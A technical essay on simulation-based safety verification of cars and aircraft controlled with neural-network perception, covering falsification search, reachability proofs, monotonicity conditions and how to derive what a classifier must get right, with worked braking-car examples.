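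Spreading out the runs was important. In one of their tests, on a wavy boundary in two dimensions with at most 150 runs, two common schemes that choose new points near the estimated boundary did worse than points scattered without regard to it, as measured by the largest gap between the true and estimated boundaries. The two schemes kept returning to the same places and tended to miss whole stretches of the boundary. The F1 score, which measures how well the estimate sorts test points into the two classes, can hide this because two estimates with similar scores may have quite different boundaries. The largest gap seems the better measure for a safety chart, since an engineer would wrongly stop looking where a stretch was missed.

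### Guided search

With two inputs, even an inefficient grid takes little computation. Adding the road's grip, the obstacle's speed, the viewing distance and the network's delay makes six inputs, and twenty values of each give 20⁶ = 64 million combinations. With that many, most engineers give up on a full map and use an optimiser to search for unsafe starting conditions.

Breach does this by trying to minimize the robustness number until it falls below zero. Donzé (2020), who created the tool, reports that companies also use it, particularly in the car industry. The search can run on M+ to find crashes unrelated to the network, or on M− to find crashes that the radar can't prevent alone.

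The optimiser can also search directly for the region of uncertainty. Let r+ and r− be the robustness of the same start with perfect and with always-wrong labels. The optimiser maximises the smaller of r+ and −r−. If this value is positive, the start is safe with perfect labels and unsafe with always-wrong ones. For the three starts in the table above, the value is −3 at 18 m/s, 3.3 at 20 m/s and −3 at 24 m/s. Each evaluation takes two runs, but neither uses images.

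How much the guidance helps depends on how rare violations are. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools and a purely random search, with ten attempts per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. One requirement is the 20-second speed limit of 120 that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested. Random search never violated it, while ForeSee, a guided tool built on Breach, did so in eight of its ten attempts, after 473 simulations on average. Another requirement limits the same car's engine speed for ten seconds. Random search found a violation in all ten attempts, after fewer than eight simulations on average.

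A guided search finds a few unsafe starting states, usually close together, because the optimiser moves towards the worst one found so far. The results therefore give little information about the rest of the chart. Even a thousand runs are a poor basis for marking any region as safe if they all ended near the same crash.

*Part-X* (2021) combines searching with mapping. The algorithm splits the input space into boxes, estimates the robustness inside each box from the runs so far, and classes the box as satisfying, violating or undecided. It then splits the undecided boxes further and puts more runs there. Khandait and colleagues say it needs the robustness to be continuous only locally, so it can handle jumps like those in the striped chart. Unlike a grid, *Part-X* also gives a bound on the probability of error, but this bound depends on the statistical model that fills in the values between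 the runs.

### Making the runs fewer or cheaper

The simulations without a network are faster than those that render images, but a detailed vehicle model can still be slow. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) describes a drone simulation in which a single run up to the faulty behaviour took over 24 seconds. A smaller model, with only the parts of the drone relevant to the property under test, took less than half a second.

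A reduced model may produce crashes that the original doesn't, and may miss crashes that the original does produce. ARIsTEO, one of the tools that Khandait and colleagues compared, checks for false crashes by rerunning every failure on the original model. If the original doesn't fail, the tool uses that run to correct the reduced model and searches again. Its developers built it for models that take hours per simulation. Missed crashes are more serious for a validity domain, because nobody has a reason to rerun a start that the reduced model wrongly predicts is safe.

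Reusing parts of runs also reduces the amount of simulation needed. Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, studied one car following another up to a junction, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight on. They simulate the approach until the distribution of the cars' final states settles, then start all three continuations from that distribution, whereas the usual method simulates the approach again for every drive. *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024) summarises the work and reports that finding a counterexample took about half as many simulator steps, and estimating the probability of a violation took about a quarter as many, with an error of around 2%.

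The method requires a specification without memory, where the current state is enough to tell whether the car is breaking the rule. "Never touch the obstacle" meets this requirement, but "Come to a stop within five seconds of braking" does not, because checking it in the second part of the drive would require knowing when the braking began. The example car's chart for always-wrong labels used the same idea in its simplest form. Every start beyond 30 m leads to the same state at 30 m, so there was no distribution to estimate and no error.

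### From a sampled chart to a proof

A chart made from sampled starting states is an estimate, however dense the samples. It leaves out the states between them, and the simulator can be slightly wrong even at the sampled states.

Suppose a simulator updates the car ten times a second and moves it, in each step, at the speed it has at the end of that step. During braking, this speed is always a little too low, so a car starting at 20 m/s stops in 32.3 m instead of 33.3 m. With perfect labels, a start at 33 m then gets a robustness of +0.7 m, when the true value is −0.3 m. A thousand steps a second reduces the error to about a centimetre, but the safety result could still be wrong in a narrow band along the boundary. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) addresses this kind of error by computing a short time interval that is certain to contain each moment at which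 a requirement becomes true or false.

A bound on how fast the robustness can change extends the results at the grid points to the starts between them. With perfect labels and no limit on the viewing distance, the example car's robustness is d0 − v²/12. It changes by 1 m for every metre of distance, and by at most 5 m for every m/s of speed, since the slope v/6 reaches 5 at 30 m/s. On a grid with steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, every start is within half a step of a grid point in both distance and speed, so its robustness differs from the value there by at most 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 m. If the robustness at a grid point is above 3 m, its whole cell is therefore safe. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the robustness is 11.7 m, well above this threshold. At 45 m and 23 m/s, it is 0.9 m, so the grid point is safe but the bound can't show that the rest of its cell is.

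This works only because the formula is known. A Simulink model has no guaranteed limit on how steeply the robustness can change, and in the striped chart the robustness jumps, so no finite limit exists there.

Reachability analysis takes a set of starting states and computes, for each moment, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from them. The sequence of these sets is called a tube. If the entire tube stays clear of the obstacle, every starting state in the set is safe, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated.

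The example car illustrates the idea without a tube. With always-wrong labels, all starts between 17 and 18 m/s and between 31 and 60 m have stopping distances between 24.1 and 27 m. They all end with at least 3 m of clearance, so one calculation proves the whole box safe. For speeds from 18 to 20 m/s, the robustness lies between −3.3 and 3 m, so the verdict is undetermined. If this box is split at 19 m/s, the upper half is entirely unsafe, though only by a few centimetres at its lower edge, while the lower half remains undetermined and needs splitting again. The undetermined strip around 19.0 m/s gets thinner with each split but never disappears completely.

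Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, use the same three verdicts for STL formulas, but split the tube in time. A tube that covers a long time step in one piece is wider than necessary, and may overlap a forbidden zone that no real run enters. Their program traces an undetermined verdict back through the formula to the pieces of tube that caused it, and recomputes only those. In a test on a two-variable oscillator, this reduced the time for which the verdict was undetermined from 4.5 of the 7 seconds studied to half a second. At one moment that they timed, computing a conclusive verdict took 0.76 seconds. Using smaller steps throughout took 4.15 seconds with the same software and 16.1 seconds with CORA, another reachability tool.

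Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) used both sampling and proof in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*. They looked for a drone design, including its masses and control gains, that would keep the drone within certain heights. They screened candidate designs with 262,144 sampled starts, then trained the best ones further. They call a design that passes on all its samples only "empirically satisfied". The samples were also coarse in time, with one step per second, so a drone could in principle break the height limit between steps. They therefore used CORA to prove that the final design meets the specification for every start in the permitted range and at every moment of the flight.

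Sampling and proof can also give different numbers for the same system. *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2026) analyses a car driven by a neural network, with random variation in how the steering and throttle respond. Random simulations put the probability of meeting the specification at about 0.98, while a guarantee from a single set of parameter values put it at at least 0.853. Both can be correct, because the guarantee counts only variations inside the set that the tube proves safe and leaves out harmless ones outside it. Proving more sets safe and adding them would raise the guaranteed figure.

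None of this is easy to apply to the Simulink car. Reachability tools need equations for every part of the system, and the hidden components that Dreossi and colleagues mention don't come with any. A car that changes gear and switches between braking modes also follows different equations at different times, so the tube has to split whenever some of its runs have switched and others haven't. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti and Collins, 2025) describes a comparison of reachability tools on seven benchmark problems, only three of which had this kind of switching.

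For a proof, any error in the region of uncertainty would also have to make it too large rather than too small. The engineer must therefore leave a box of starts out of U− if it is undetermined with always-wrong labels, and keep it in U+ if it is undetermined with perfect labels. This adds work later but never hides a start where the network matters. The grid with 8 m/s steps instead made the region too small and could hide such starts. Dreossi and colleagues say that their framework could support a proof of safety if a verifier handled both M+ and M− and there were a systematic way to cover the whole region of uncertainty. Covering the region requires the real network, or at least some reliable facts about its errors.

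## Why an always-wrong classifier is not always the worst case

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues write that U+ is "expected" to contain U−. In other words, a start that is safe when every label is wrong should also be safe when every label is right. This isn't true of every car, and even where it is true, it isn't enough. A real network gets some images right and others wrong. The two charts bound its behaviour only if every mixture of right and wrong labels gives a result between the two extremes:

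robustness with always-wrong labels ≤ robustness with the real labels ≤ robustness with perfect labels

If the first inequality fails, the engineer may judge a starting state safe when the real car can crash from it. If the second fails, the engineer may blame the brakes for a crash that the real car avoids.

The simple braking car satisfies both inequalities because an obstacle is always in the lane, so a correct label can only make the car brake earlier. But small, sensible changes to the controller or the truth rule can make either inequality false.

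### Errors that come and go

Suppose the engineer adds two safety features. The first is a filter that waits for three "obstacle" labels in a row before braking. The second is a fault monitor that compares the camera with a second sensor, which gives too many false alarms to control the brakes alone. If the second sensor reports an obstacle and the camera misses it three times in a row, the monitor treats the camera as broken and brakes.

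The car starts 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, so it takes images at 45 m, 43 m, 41 m and so on:

| Labels | Brakes start at | Triggered by | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit, hit, hit | 41 m | filter | 7.7 m |
| miss, miss, miss | 41 m | fault monitor | 7.7 m |
| miss, miss, hit, repeated | 30 m | radar | −3.3 m |

In the last row, each hit resets the monitor's count and each miss resets the filter's, so neither count reaches three. The car collides with the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, although it is safe with both perfect labels and always-wrong ones.

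Many other patterns have the same effect. The car needs 33.3 m to stop, so the labels for the six images from 45 m to 35 m determine the outcome. Six labels allow 64 patterns, and the 26 that contain no three equal labels in a row all end in a crash. The other 38 are safe, including the one the always-wrong classifier produces.

The rest of the chart is just as misleading. Perfect and always-wrong labels trigger this car's brakes at the same moment from every starting state, so U+ and U− are identical and the region of uncertainty is empty. An engineer would wrongly conclude that the camera never matters. U+ does contain U−, as Dreossi and colleagues expect, but this doesn't show what happens when only some of the labels are wrong.

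Changing labels contributed to a real crash in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" caused the software to treat her as travelling in the same direction as the car, in the next lane. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators linking the failed prediction to the repeated label changes.

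It's unclear whether one constant wrong label would have led to a better outcome, because the software couldn't classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. Still, the investigators' account suggests that the order of the labels mattered as well as how many were wrong.

### A false alarm that prevents a crash

The upper bound can fail even without a filter or a fault monitor. For example, suppose the simple controller brakes at the first "obstacle" label and the truth rule returns "obstacle" only within 45 m. The car starts 60 m from the obstacle at 24 m/s, so it needs 48 m to stop and travels 2.4 m between images.

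The perfect classifier returns "no obstacle" for the first seven images and "obstacle" at 43.2 m, which is too late, and the car crashes with a robustness of −4.8 m. A network that recognises the obstacle at 60 m makes an error under the truth rule, but because of this error the car stops with 12 m to spare. A false alarm in any of the first five images, the last of them at 50.4 m, prevents the crash.

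The always-wrong classifier makes the same helpful error at 60 m. This start is therefore in U− but not in U+, so U+ doesn't contain U−.

A longer distance limit would fix this example, but the same problem occurs at higher speeds. With a limit of 100 m, it occurs above 34.6 m/s (125 km/h), where the car needs more than 100 m to stop.

### What the 2017 algorithm returns

The algorithm of Dreossi and colleagues returns every start that is unsafe with perfect labels, together with the failures that the search with the real network has found. Dreossi and colleagues also state that all these counterexamples are for the real model, with its actual network. The output contradicts that statement for the start at 24 m/s and 60 m if the network recognises the obstacle at 60 m, because the algorithm returns this start but the real car stops in time.

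The returned starts are also incomplete as counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues define a counterexample as a starting state and a full sequence of inputs, which for the real car includes the images. A violation with perfect labels specifies only a speed and a distance. Completing it requires images that the network labels exactly as the truth rule does, all the way to the crash. With those images, the real car follows the simulated path and the counterexample is genuine. At dusk, a network might well miss the obstacle until 45 m, but in clear daylight such images may not exist. It would be safer to call these starts candidates and rerun each one with the real network and rendered images.

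The failure at 20 m/s and 45 m is more dangerous because it leaves a crash undetected. The algorithm looks for network errors only in the region of uncertainty, which is empty for the car with the fault monitor, so it never tests the network. The same gap would affect the safety proof that Dreossi and colleagues hope to build on their framework. A verifier could confirm both charts, find nothing to check in the empty region of uncertainty, and wrongly declare the car safe.

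Skipping M− avoids this problem. The search then includes the start at 20 m/s and 45 m, and it no longer depends on always-wrong labels being the worst case.

### When the two extremes bound every run

Both bounds hold if the system is monotone, meaning it preserves an ordering. If one run starts in a higher state than another and always receives inputs at least as high, its state stays at least as high. Angeli and Sontag, in *Monotone Control Systems*, extended the definition of monotonicity to systems with inputs in order to study signalling inside cells.

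For the braking car, "higher" means safer. Write s ≥ s′ if the car in state s is at least as far from the obstacle as in s′, is no faster, and has its brakes on whenever they are on in s′. Let c be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and let F(s, c) be the state one step later. The condition is:

if s ≥ s′ and c ≥ c′, then F(s, c) ≥ F(s′, c′)

The proof compares three runs that start in the same state. At step k, the car is in state p(k) with perfect labels, r(k) with the real network, and w(k) with always-wrong labels. The claim is that p(k) ≥ r(k) ≥ w(k) at every step.

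1. At step 0, all three runs are in the same state, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds at step k. The perfect run's next label has correctness 1, the real run's has some value c, and the always-wrong run's has 0. Since 1 ≥ c ≥ 0, the condition gives F(p(k), 1) ≥ F(r(k), c) ≥ F(w(k), 0). These are the three states at step k + 1, so the claim holds there too.

The real car's distance from the obstacle therefore lies between those of the other two cars at every step. Robustness is the smallest distance in a run, so the real car's robustness also lies between theirs. So every run that starts in U− is safe and every run that starts outside U+ is unsafe, whatever errors the classifier makes.

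Both counterexamples violate the condition because the car brakes if the label is wrong and carries on if it is right. The car with the fault monitor does this at the third label, after two misses, and the car with the 45 m limit does it at 60 m.

The condition also has to hold when the two states differ, because the runs are in different states after the first label that differs. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) proves a similar result for systems with a feedback controller, and it requires the controller to preserve the order too. For a car, this means a safer state must never lead to weaker braking. Many controllers deliberately do the opposite, braking gently when the obstacle is far away and hard when it is close.

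Even the example car's radar violates this condition. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with their brakes off, one at 31 m and the other at 30 m. The radar brakes only the nearer car, which then becomes the slower one, so the ordering is lost. The bounds still hold because the proof only compares runs from the same start at the same moment. Those runs are in the same place until one of them brakes, so the proof never compares the 31 m and 30 m pair. The condition is therefore sufficient, but stricter than necessary for this car.

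Monotone systems can support tighter bounds than the two stand-ins give. In *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026) build an upper and a lower simplified model of a monotone system. Under certain specifications, a controller that works for the upper model can be adapted to the real system, and if no controller works for the lower model, none works for the real system. A finer grid can make the gap between the models as small as desired. But the gap between the two stand-ins' bounds depends on the car, and more simulation won't narrow it. At 20 m/s and 60 m, the bounds are −3.3 m and 26.7 m.

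### Separate worst cases for misses and false alarms

The always-wrong classifier misses every obstacle and reports obstacles that aren't there. For the specification "never touch the obstacle", a miss can cause a crash, while a false alarm can only start the brakes early. An ordering by correctness treats both errors as equally bad, which is why the 45 m rule caused trouble.

The solution is to order the labels themselves, with "obstacle" above "no obstacle". The worst case is then a stand-in that never reports an obstacle, and the best case is one that always does. From 60 m at 24 m/s, the robustness is −18 m in the worst case, −4.8 m with the perfect classifier, and 12 m in the best case. The proof works as before if c represents the label instead of whether the label is correct. This ordering also works for the filter that waits for three detections, because an extra "obstacle" label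 never delays braking, but not for the fault monitor, which brakes because of misses.

False alarms need their own specification. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, and the road ahead of them is empty. A false alarm makes the first car brake fully. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car needs 20 m more to stop than the first, so they collide. The stand-in that never reports an obstacle is therefore the best case for the specification "no rear-end collision".

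*Certified Control* (2021) calls emergency braking on a highway with no obstacle "clearly unacceptable". It argues that a safety monitor should intervene only when necessary, work in a wide range of conditions and be simple enough to verify. It also argues that a conventional monitor can't meet all three goals at once. The first two require sophisticated perception, which makes verification difficult.

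Even when only false alarms are considered, a stand-in that always reports an obstacle may not be the worst case. It makes the car brake at the first image, when the following car may still be 40 m behind. A single false alarm a few seconds later, when the gap has closed to 15 m, could cause a collision that the earlier braking would have avoided.

### Monotonic safety in a braking car and a water tank

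*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when engineers assume an ordering that holds only most of the time. The goal was to calculate the probability that a system stays safe, given how often its perception fails, rather than to compare perfect and always-wrong classifiers.

The first system is a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with a neural network called YOLO to detect it. The controller chooses between no braking, light braking and full braking, and reacts only if the network detected the obstacle in at least two of the last three images. The second system keeps the water in several draining tanks from running out or overflowing, using an unreliable estimate of each level. The assumptions are that a car is safer if it is farther away or slower, and that a tank is safer if its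 level is closer to the middle.

These assumptions make the calculation faster. The computer model divides distance and speed into boxes, and a car somewhere in one box may be in any of several boxes a step later. A program that computes the worst case has to follow every possibility. Cleaveland and colleagues delete the transitions to boxes they assume are safer and keep the more dangerous ones. They prove that this leaves the worst-case probability unchanged if the assumption holds.

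They also show with small examples that each assumption can fail:

- **Distance:** A car approaches at 11 m/s, takes one image per second and can brake at 10 m/s². Its chance of detecting the obstacle is 35% at 13 m and 30% at 14 m. If it misses the first time, it travels 11 m and can no longer stop. It stays safe with a probability of 31.5% from 13 m but only 29.6% from 14 m.
- **Speed:** Another car detects the obstacle half the time, and brakes at 10 m/s² within 11 m but only 3 m/s² beyond that. From 20 m, it stays safe with a probability of 50% at 9 m/s and 34% at 8 m/s. The faster car reaches the zone of hard braking one image sooner.
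- **Water level:** A tank holds 100 units, loses 3 per step and gains 40 whenever the controller fills it. Its sensor reads "empty" 40% of the time and "full" otherwise. Over four steps, the tank stays safe with a probability of 69% from a level of 10, but only 48% from a level of 40, because two fillings are then enough to make it overflow.

The distance example depends on a detection rate that changes with distance, so it doesn't apply to stand-ins that are always right or always wrong, but the speed example does. Suppose one car is 12 m away and moving at 5 m/s, another is 11 m away and moving at 6 m/s, and both receive a correct label. The first brakes lightly and is still moving at 2 m/s a second later, while the second brakes hard and stops. The car that started farther away and slower is now the faster one, which breaks the condition in the proof. The Simulink car of Dreossi and colleagues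 also changes its braking mode as the danger grows, so it may not be monotone either.

Deleting transitions made the calculation about ten times faster for the car and up to a hundred times faster for the tanks, where some of the original models took more than an hour. A variant that samples only some of the possible choices saved even more time. When the car started at 130 m and 18 m/s, ten samples of the original model took 603 seconds and gave a safety probability of 0.962, while one sample of the reduced model took 11 seconds and gave a more cautious 0.831.

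To check whether the reduced model overestimated safety, Cleaveland and colleagues simulated 300 drives with the real network, starting from 160 m at 20 m/s. Twenty ended in a crash. The reduced model gave a lower probability of safety than the simulations, so its estimate was conservative.

Cleaveland and colleagues then built models small enough to check every possible choice. For a car starting at 9 m and 1.2 m/s, the reduced model gave a worst-case probability of avoiding a collision of 0.990, but the true value was 0.986. For a small water tank, the reduced model gave a worst-case probability of safety of 0.303 instead of 0.261. In the car model, the assumption held under every choice for 15 of the 17 pairs of states involved. For the other two pairs, it held under only 50% and 66% of the choices. They think these two pairs were close to a point where the controller changes its braking.

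Assuming monotonic safety saves a lot of time, but the result is no longer a guaranteed bound. The larger car model probably still overestimated the danger because dividing distance and speed into boxes exaggerates it enough to offset a small error in the other direction, but an engineer can't count on that. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later proved a bound for a similar car without the assumption.

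### Testing a system for monotonicity

The easiest test uses the two charts the engineer already has. If any start is in U− but not in U+, the extremes are in the wrong order. This test detects the false alarm at 60 m but not the intermittent errors at 45 m.

Reading the controller's code can also reveal signs that an always-wrong classifier may not be the worst case. These signs are any logic that reacts to missing detections (such as a fault monitor or a timeout), any distance limit in the truth rule, and braking that gets stronger as the obstacle gets closer.

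For smooth equations, engineers can check derivatives. In the version that Saoud and Arcak use, increasing any current variable or input must never decrease any variable at the next step. The car's physics pass if the engineer uses minus the speed, written u, so that higher values are safer for both variables. With ten steps a second and deceleration a, the equations in a simple model are:

next d = d + 0.1u

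next u = u + 0.1a

Every coefficient is positive or zero, but this covers only the physics. A controller that switches between braking modes has jumps where no derivative exists.

Saoud and colleagues also describe a graphical test for whether reversing some variables, as with u, could make a system monotone. The engineer draws an arrow from each variable to every other variable it affects, marked plus if the two rise together and minus if one falls as the other rises. The system passes if each arrow's sign is the same in every state and no loop, ignoring the direction of the arrows, has an odd number of minuses. The car fails if its controller brakes harder as the distance shrinks. More distance then means less braking, more braking means less speed, and more speed means less distance, which makes a loop with three minuses. Most controllers that adjust their braking to the danger will fail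 for the same reason, although the bounds may still hold, as they do for the car with the radar.

A more direct test is to simulate a run with some pattern of errors, correct one wrong label and run it again. The robustness should never go down. But for the car with the fault monitor, starting at 20 m/s and 45 m, one correction lowers it from 7.7 m to 1.7 m. With six misses, the monitor brakes at 41 m. If the third label is correct, the monitor restarts its count and doesn't brake until 35 m.

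These runs need no images, so an engineer can test thousands of patterns. From 45 m, the car takes eight images before the radar brakes, so the engineer can easily run all 256 patterns and find the true worst case. From 60 m, a single start has 32,768 patterns, and running them all for every start on a chart takes a lot of computation. Testing only a sample of patterns can show that the bounds fail, but it can't prove that they hold.

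When an always-wrong classifier is not the worst case, the engineer can sometimes still get a valid lower bound by sending different labels to different parts of the system. The filter brakes later if it receives only misses, and the fault monitor brakes later if it receives only hits, so the engineer can send misses to the filter and hits to the monitor in the same simulation. Neither triggers, the radar brakes at 30 m, and the robustness is −3.3 m, which is the true worst case here. The idea is related to mixed-monotone systems, which *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (2017) describes as a more general class than monotone ones. In other systems, splitting the label this way may be too pessimistic, because a real camera sends the same label to both parts. An arbitrary classifier avoids this problem because it can choose any label at each step but has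 to send the same one to every part.

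## Allowing every wrong label and working out what the classifier must get right

With two labels, an arbitrary classifier may return either 0 or 1 for each image, regardless of the scene or what it returned before. To simulate it, a program follows both possibilities at every image, so a single starting state leads to a tree of runs. That state is safe only if every run in the tree satisfies the specification.

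The tree is an over-approximation because it contains every run the real car can produce, along with many it can't. Suppose the real car and the simulated one begin in the same state. Whatever label the real network returns for the first image, one branch of the tree has the same label. On that branch both cars reach the same next state, and the argument repeats for every later image. It holds for any controller, including those that aren't monotone, as long as the tree has a branch for every possible output. If the network sometimes returns nothing in time for the controller, "no label" is a third possibility and needs its own branch.

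The always-wrong classifier and the perfect one are also branches, so every start in U±, the set of starts that are safe with an arbitrary classifier, is in both U− and U+. For the car with the filter and the fault monitor, the start at 20 m/s and 45 m is in U− and U+ but not in U±, because one branch repeats the pattern of two misses and a hit. If the engineer uses U± in place of U−, the region of uncertainty becomes U+ \ U±, which includes this start, so the search for network errors covers a case that the 2017 algorithm skips.

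The tree can also show that no network could prevent a crash, but only if every branch ends in one. With the 45 m truth rule, not every branch from the start at 24 m/s and 60 m does, because a false alarm can prevent the crash.

### Working backwards from a crash

Five seconds of driving produce 50 images, which can be labeled in 2^50 ways, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that simulated a million runs per second would need almost 36 years to try them all from one starting state.

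Most of that work would be repetition. After ten images, the car with the fault monitor is at the same distance and speed on every branch where it hasn't braked yet. These branches differ only in the current streak of labels, which is one hit, two hits, one miss or two misses. Hundreds of histories have led to just four states, and what happens next depends only on the state.

A program can therefore work on states instead of sequences:

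1. Start with the set K of all states in which the car isn't touching the obstacle.
2. From each state in K, simulate one camera interval with each label. Remove the state if any label leads to a collision on the way or to a state outside K.
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller K until a pass removes nothing.

In symbols, each pass computes

next K = {s in K : step(s, y) is in K for every label y}.

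No label can take the car out of the final K, so a car that starts in K stays safe however long it drives. Engineers call such a set an invariant. From every state that the program removed, some sequence of labels leads to a crash.

For the fault-monitor car at 20 m/s, the program first removes the states where the brakes are still off at 33 m, because the car can no longer stop in time. After two hits or two misses in a row, a third matching label from the image at 35 m would start the brakes, but the other label wouldn't. After a shorter streak, neither label would. Every state at 35 m with the brakes off therefore has a label that leads to a removed state at 33 m, so the program removes it too. It removes the states at 37 m, 39 m and so on for the same reason, however far away the car starts. Starts with the brakes off remain only below 19.0 m/s, where the radar is enough.

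The amount of computation depends on the number of states. A grid of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, up to 60 m and 30 m/s, has 180,000 points. With the brakes on or off, that makes 360,000 states and 720,000 simulations of a tenth of a second each. A longer drive adds passes, but each additional image no longer doubles the work. The main difficulty is extra variables, since three more with 100 values each would bring the total to 360 billion states.

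A grid also makes the final K somewhat too small. To keep the guarantee, the program has to remove a whole cell if any part of it can reach a removed cell.

The arbitrary classifier itself causes a more serious kind of pessimism. For the original braking car, U± is the same as U−. If that car starts 200 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it takes 84 images while it can still stop. One branch misses the obstacle in all 84, so the start counts as unsafe. The computation does not account for how much rarer a network that fails 84 times in a row is than one that fails once. The only precaution it yields is to stay below 19.0 m/s.

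### How many images the car can miss

The computation becomes more useful if step 2 instead keeps a state when *at least one* label leads to a state in K. The result is the set of states from which the car can still avoid a crash. The network must then never return a label that takes the car out of this set.

When the original car is 45 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, it must start braking by 33.3 m to avoid a collision. It takes images at 45, 43, 41, 39, 37 and 35 m. If the network misses the obstacle in the first five and detects it in the sixth, the car stops with 1.7 m to spare. If it misses all six, the next image comes at 33 m, which is 0.3 m too late. The network must therefore detect the obstacle by the sixth image.

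From this start, the car stays safe if and only if the network returns "obstacle" for at least one of the first six images, so this is the weakest requirement that guarantees safety.

For other starts where the radar isn't enough, the number of images that arrive in time is

(d0 − v²/12) / (0.1 × v), rounded up,

and the car can miss one fewer than that. At 45 m:

| Speed | Must brake by | Images in time | Misses it survives |
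|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 27 m (the radar does this) | not needed | any number |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 6 | 5 |
| 22 m/s | 40.3 m | 3 | 2 |
| 23 m/s | 44.1 m | 1 | 0 |

An extra 3 m/s (11 km/h) uses up the whole allowance, and even a small delay reduces it. If the network takes 0.2 seconds per image, only four images from the 20 m/s start lead to braking in time, so the car can tolerate three misses. The formula also assumes that the camera takes its first picture at exactly 45 m. An engineer who doesn't know the timing should round down instead of up, which, without the delay, leaves five images and allows four misses.

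If a car's filter waits for three detections in a row, the requirement on the classifier has to specify a pattern of labels, because a count of misses isn't enough. Starting at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, the car needs three "obstacle" labels in a row within the first six images. No single miss causes a crash. Misses in the third and sixth images do, but misses in the fourth, fifth and sixth don't, because the car is already braking by then.

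*The missing link* (2021) makes a similar count for an automated car braking for a stopped car ahead, again at 10 images per second. Interrupting the braking for five images is enough to cause a crash. But the car's tracker drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. *The missing link* counts a drive as hazardous if it contains 14 misses in any order. This is cautious, because scattered misses don't make the tracker drop the stopped car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the scenario for a monitor but treats even one miss within a region of interest as hazardous.

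*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions in papers on cyber-physical systems, found that few of the papers state what they assume about perception, even when they claim safety.

### Deriving a requirement for an aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derived such a requirement automatically. Their example is TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

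Păsăreanu and colleagues left out the camera and the network, and modeled everything else as a machine with a finite number of states. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is left of the line, near it or right of it, with boundaries at 2.7 m, and it points left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The three positions and three headings give nine possible estimates.

They first gave the controller the true position at every step, and their tool found no violations. They then allowed any of the nine estimates at any step, regardless of the true position. In this coarse model, two bad estimates are enough to cause a violation. If the aircraft is on the line and the network places it to the left, the controller turns it right. If the network makes the same mistake again, the controller turns the aircraft further right, past its permitted angle.

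The next task was to find the *weakest assumption*, which allows every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe and forbids all others. A stronger assumption would also guarantee safety, but would reject some networks for harmless errors. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft into one machine, with an error state for violations. Hide everything except the true positions and the estimates.
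2. Mark as an error every state from which the machine can reach the error state without another estimate. At that point, no estimate can prevent the violation.
3. Merge the states that the same visible history could lead to. If one of them is an error, mark the whole group as an error.
4. Send all sequences that the machine can never produce to a harmless end state, so that the assumption doesn't restrict them.
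5. Delete the error state and every transition into it. The remaining machine is the assumption.

The braking car would need an additional step. After the sixth miss a crash is certain, but it happens two and a half to three seconds later, and the camera takes many more images in between. Step 2 goes back only as far as the last of those images. The program would also have to mark every state in which all labels lead to an error, and repeat this until it reached the sixth miss. The coarse taxiway model doesn't need this step, because every position the aircraft can reach still has at least one safe estimate.

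Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the forbidden estimates to derive local requirements, which apply to one image at a time. One applies when the aircraft is more than 2.7 m right of the line and pointing more than 11.7 degrees to the right. Only a left turn keeps it safe, and only three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left: the correct one, "right of the line, pointing straight" and "near the line, pointing right". The network may therefore be one band off in either position or angle, but not in both. If the aircraft is that far right but pointing straight ahead, six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

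A network that meets all the local requirements also satisfies the weakest assumption, but the local requirements are stricter because they ignore what came before. For the braking car at 20 m/s, a local requirement would be to return "obstacle" in every image taken between 33.3 and 35.3 m. Exactly one image falls in that strip, so meeting the requirement prevents a crash. A network that detects the obstacle at 45 m but misses it at 35 m would violate the requirement, even though the car would already be braking.

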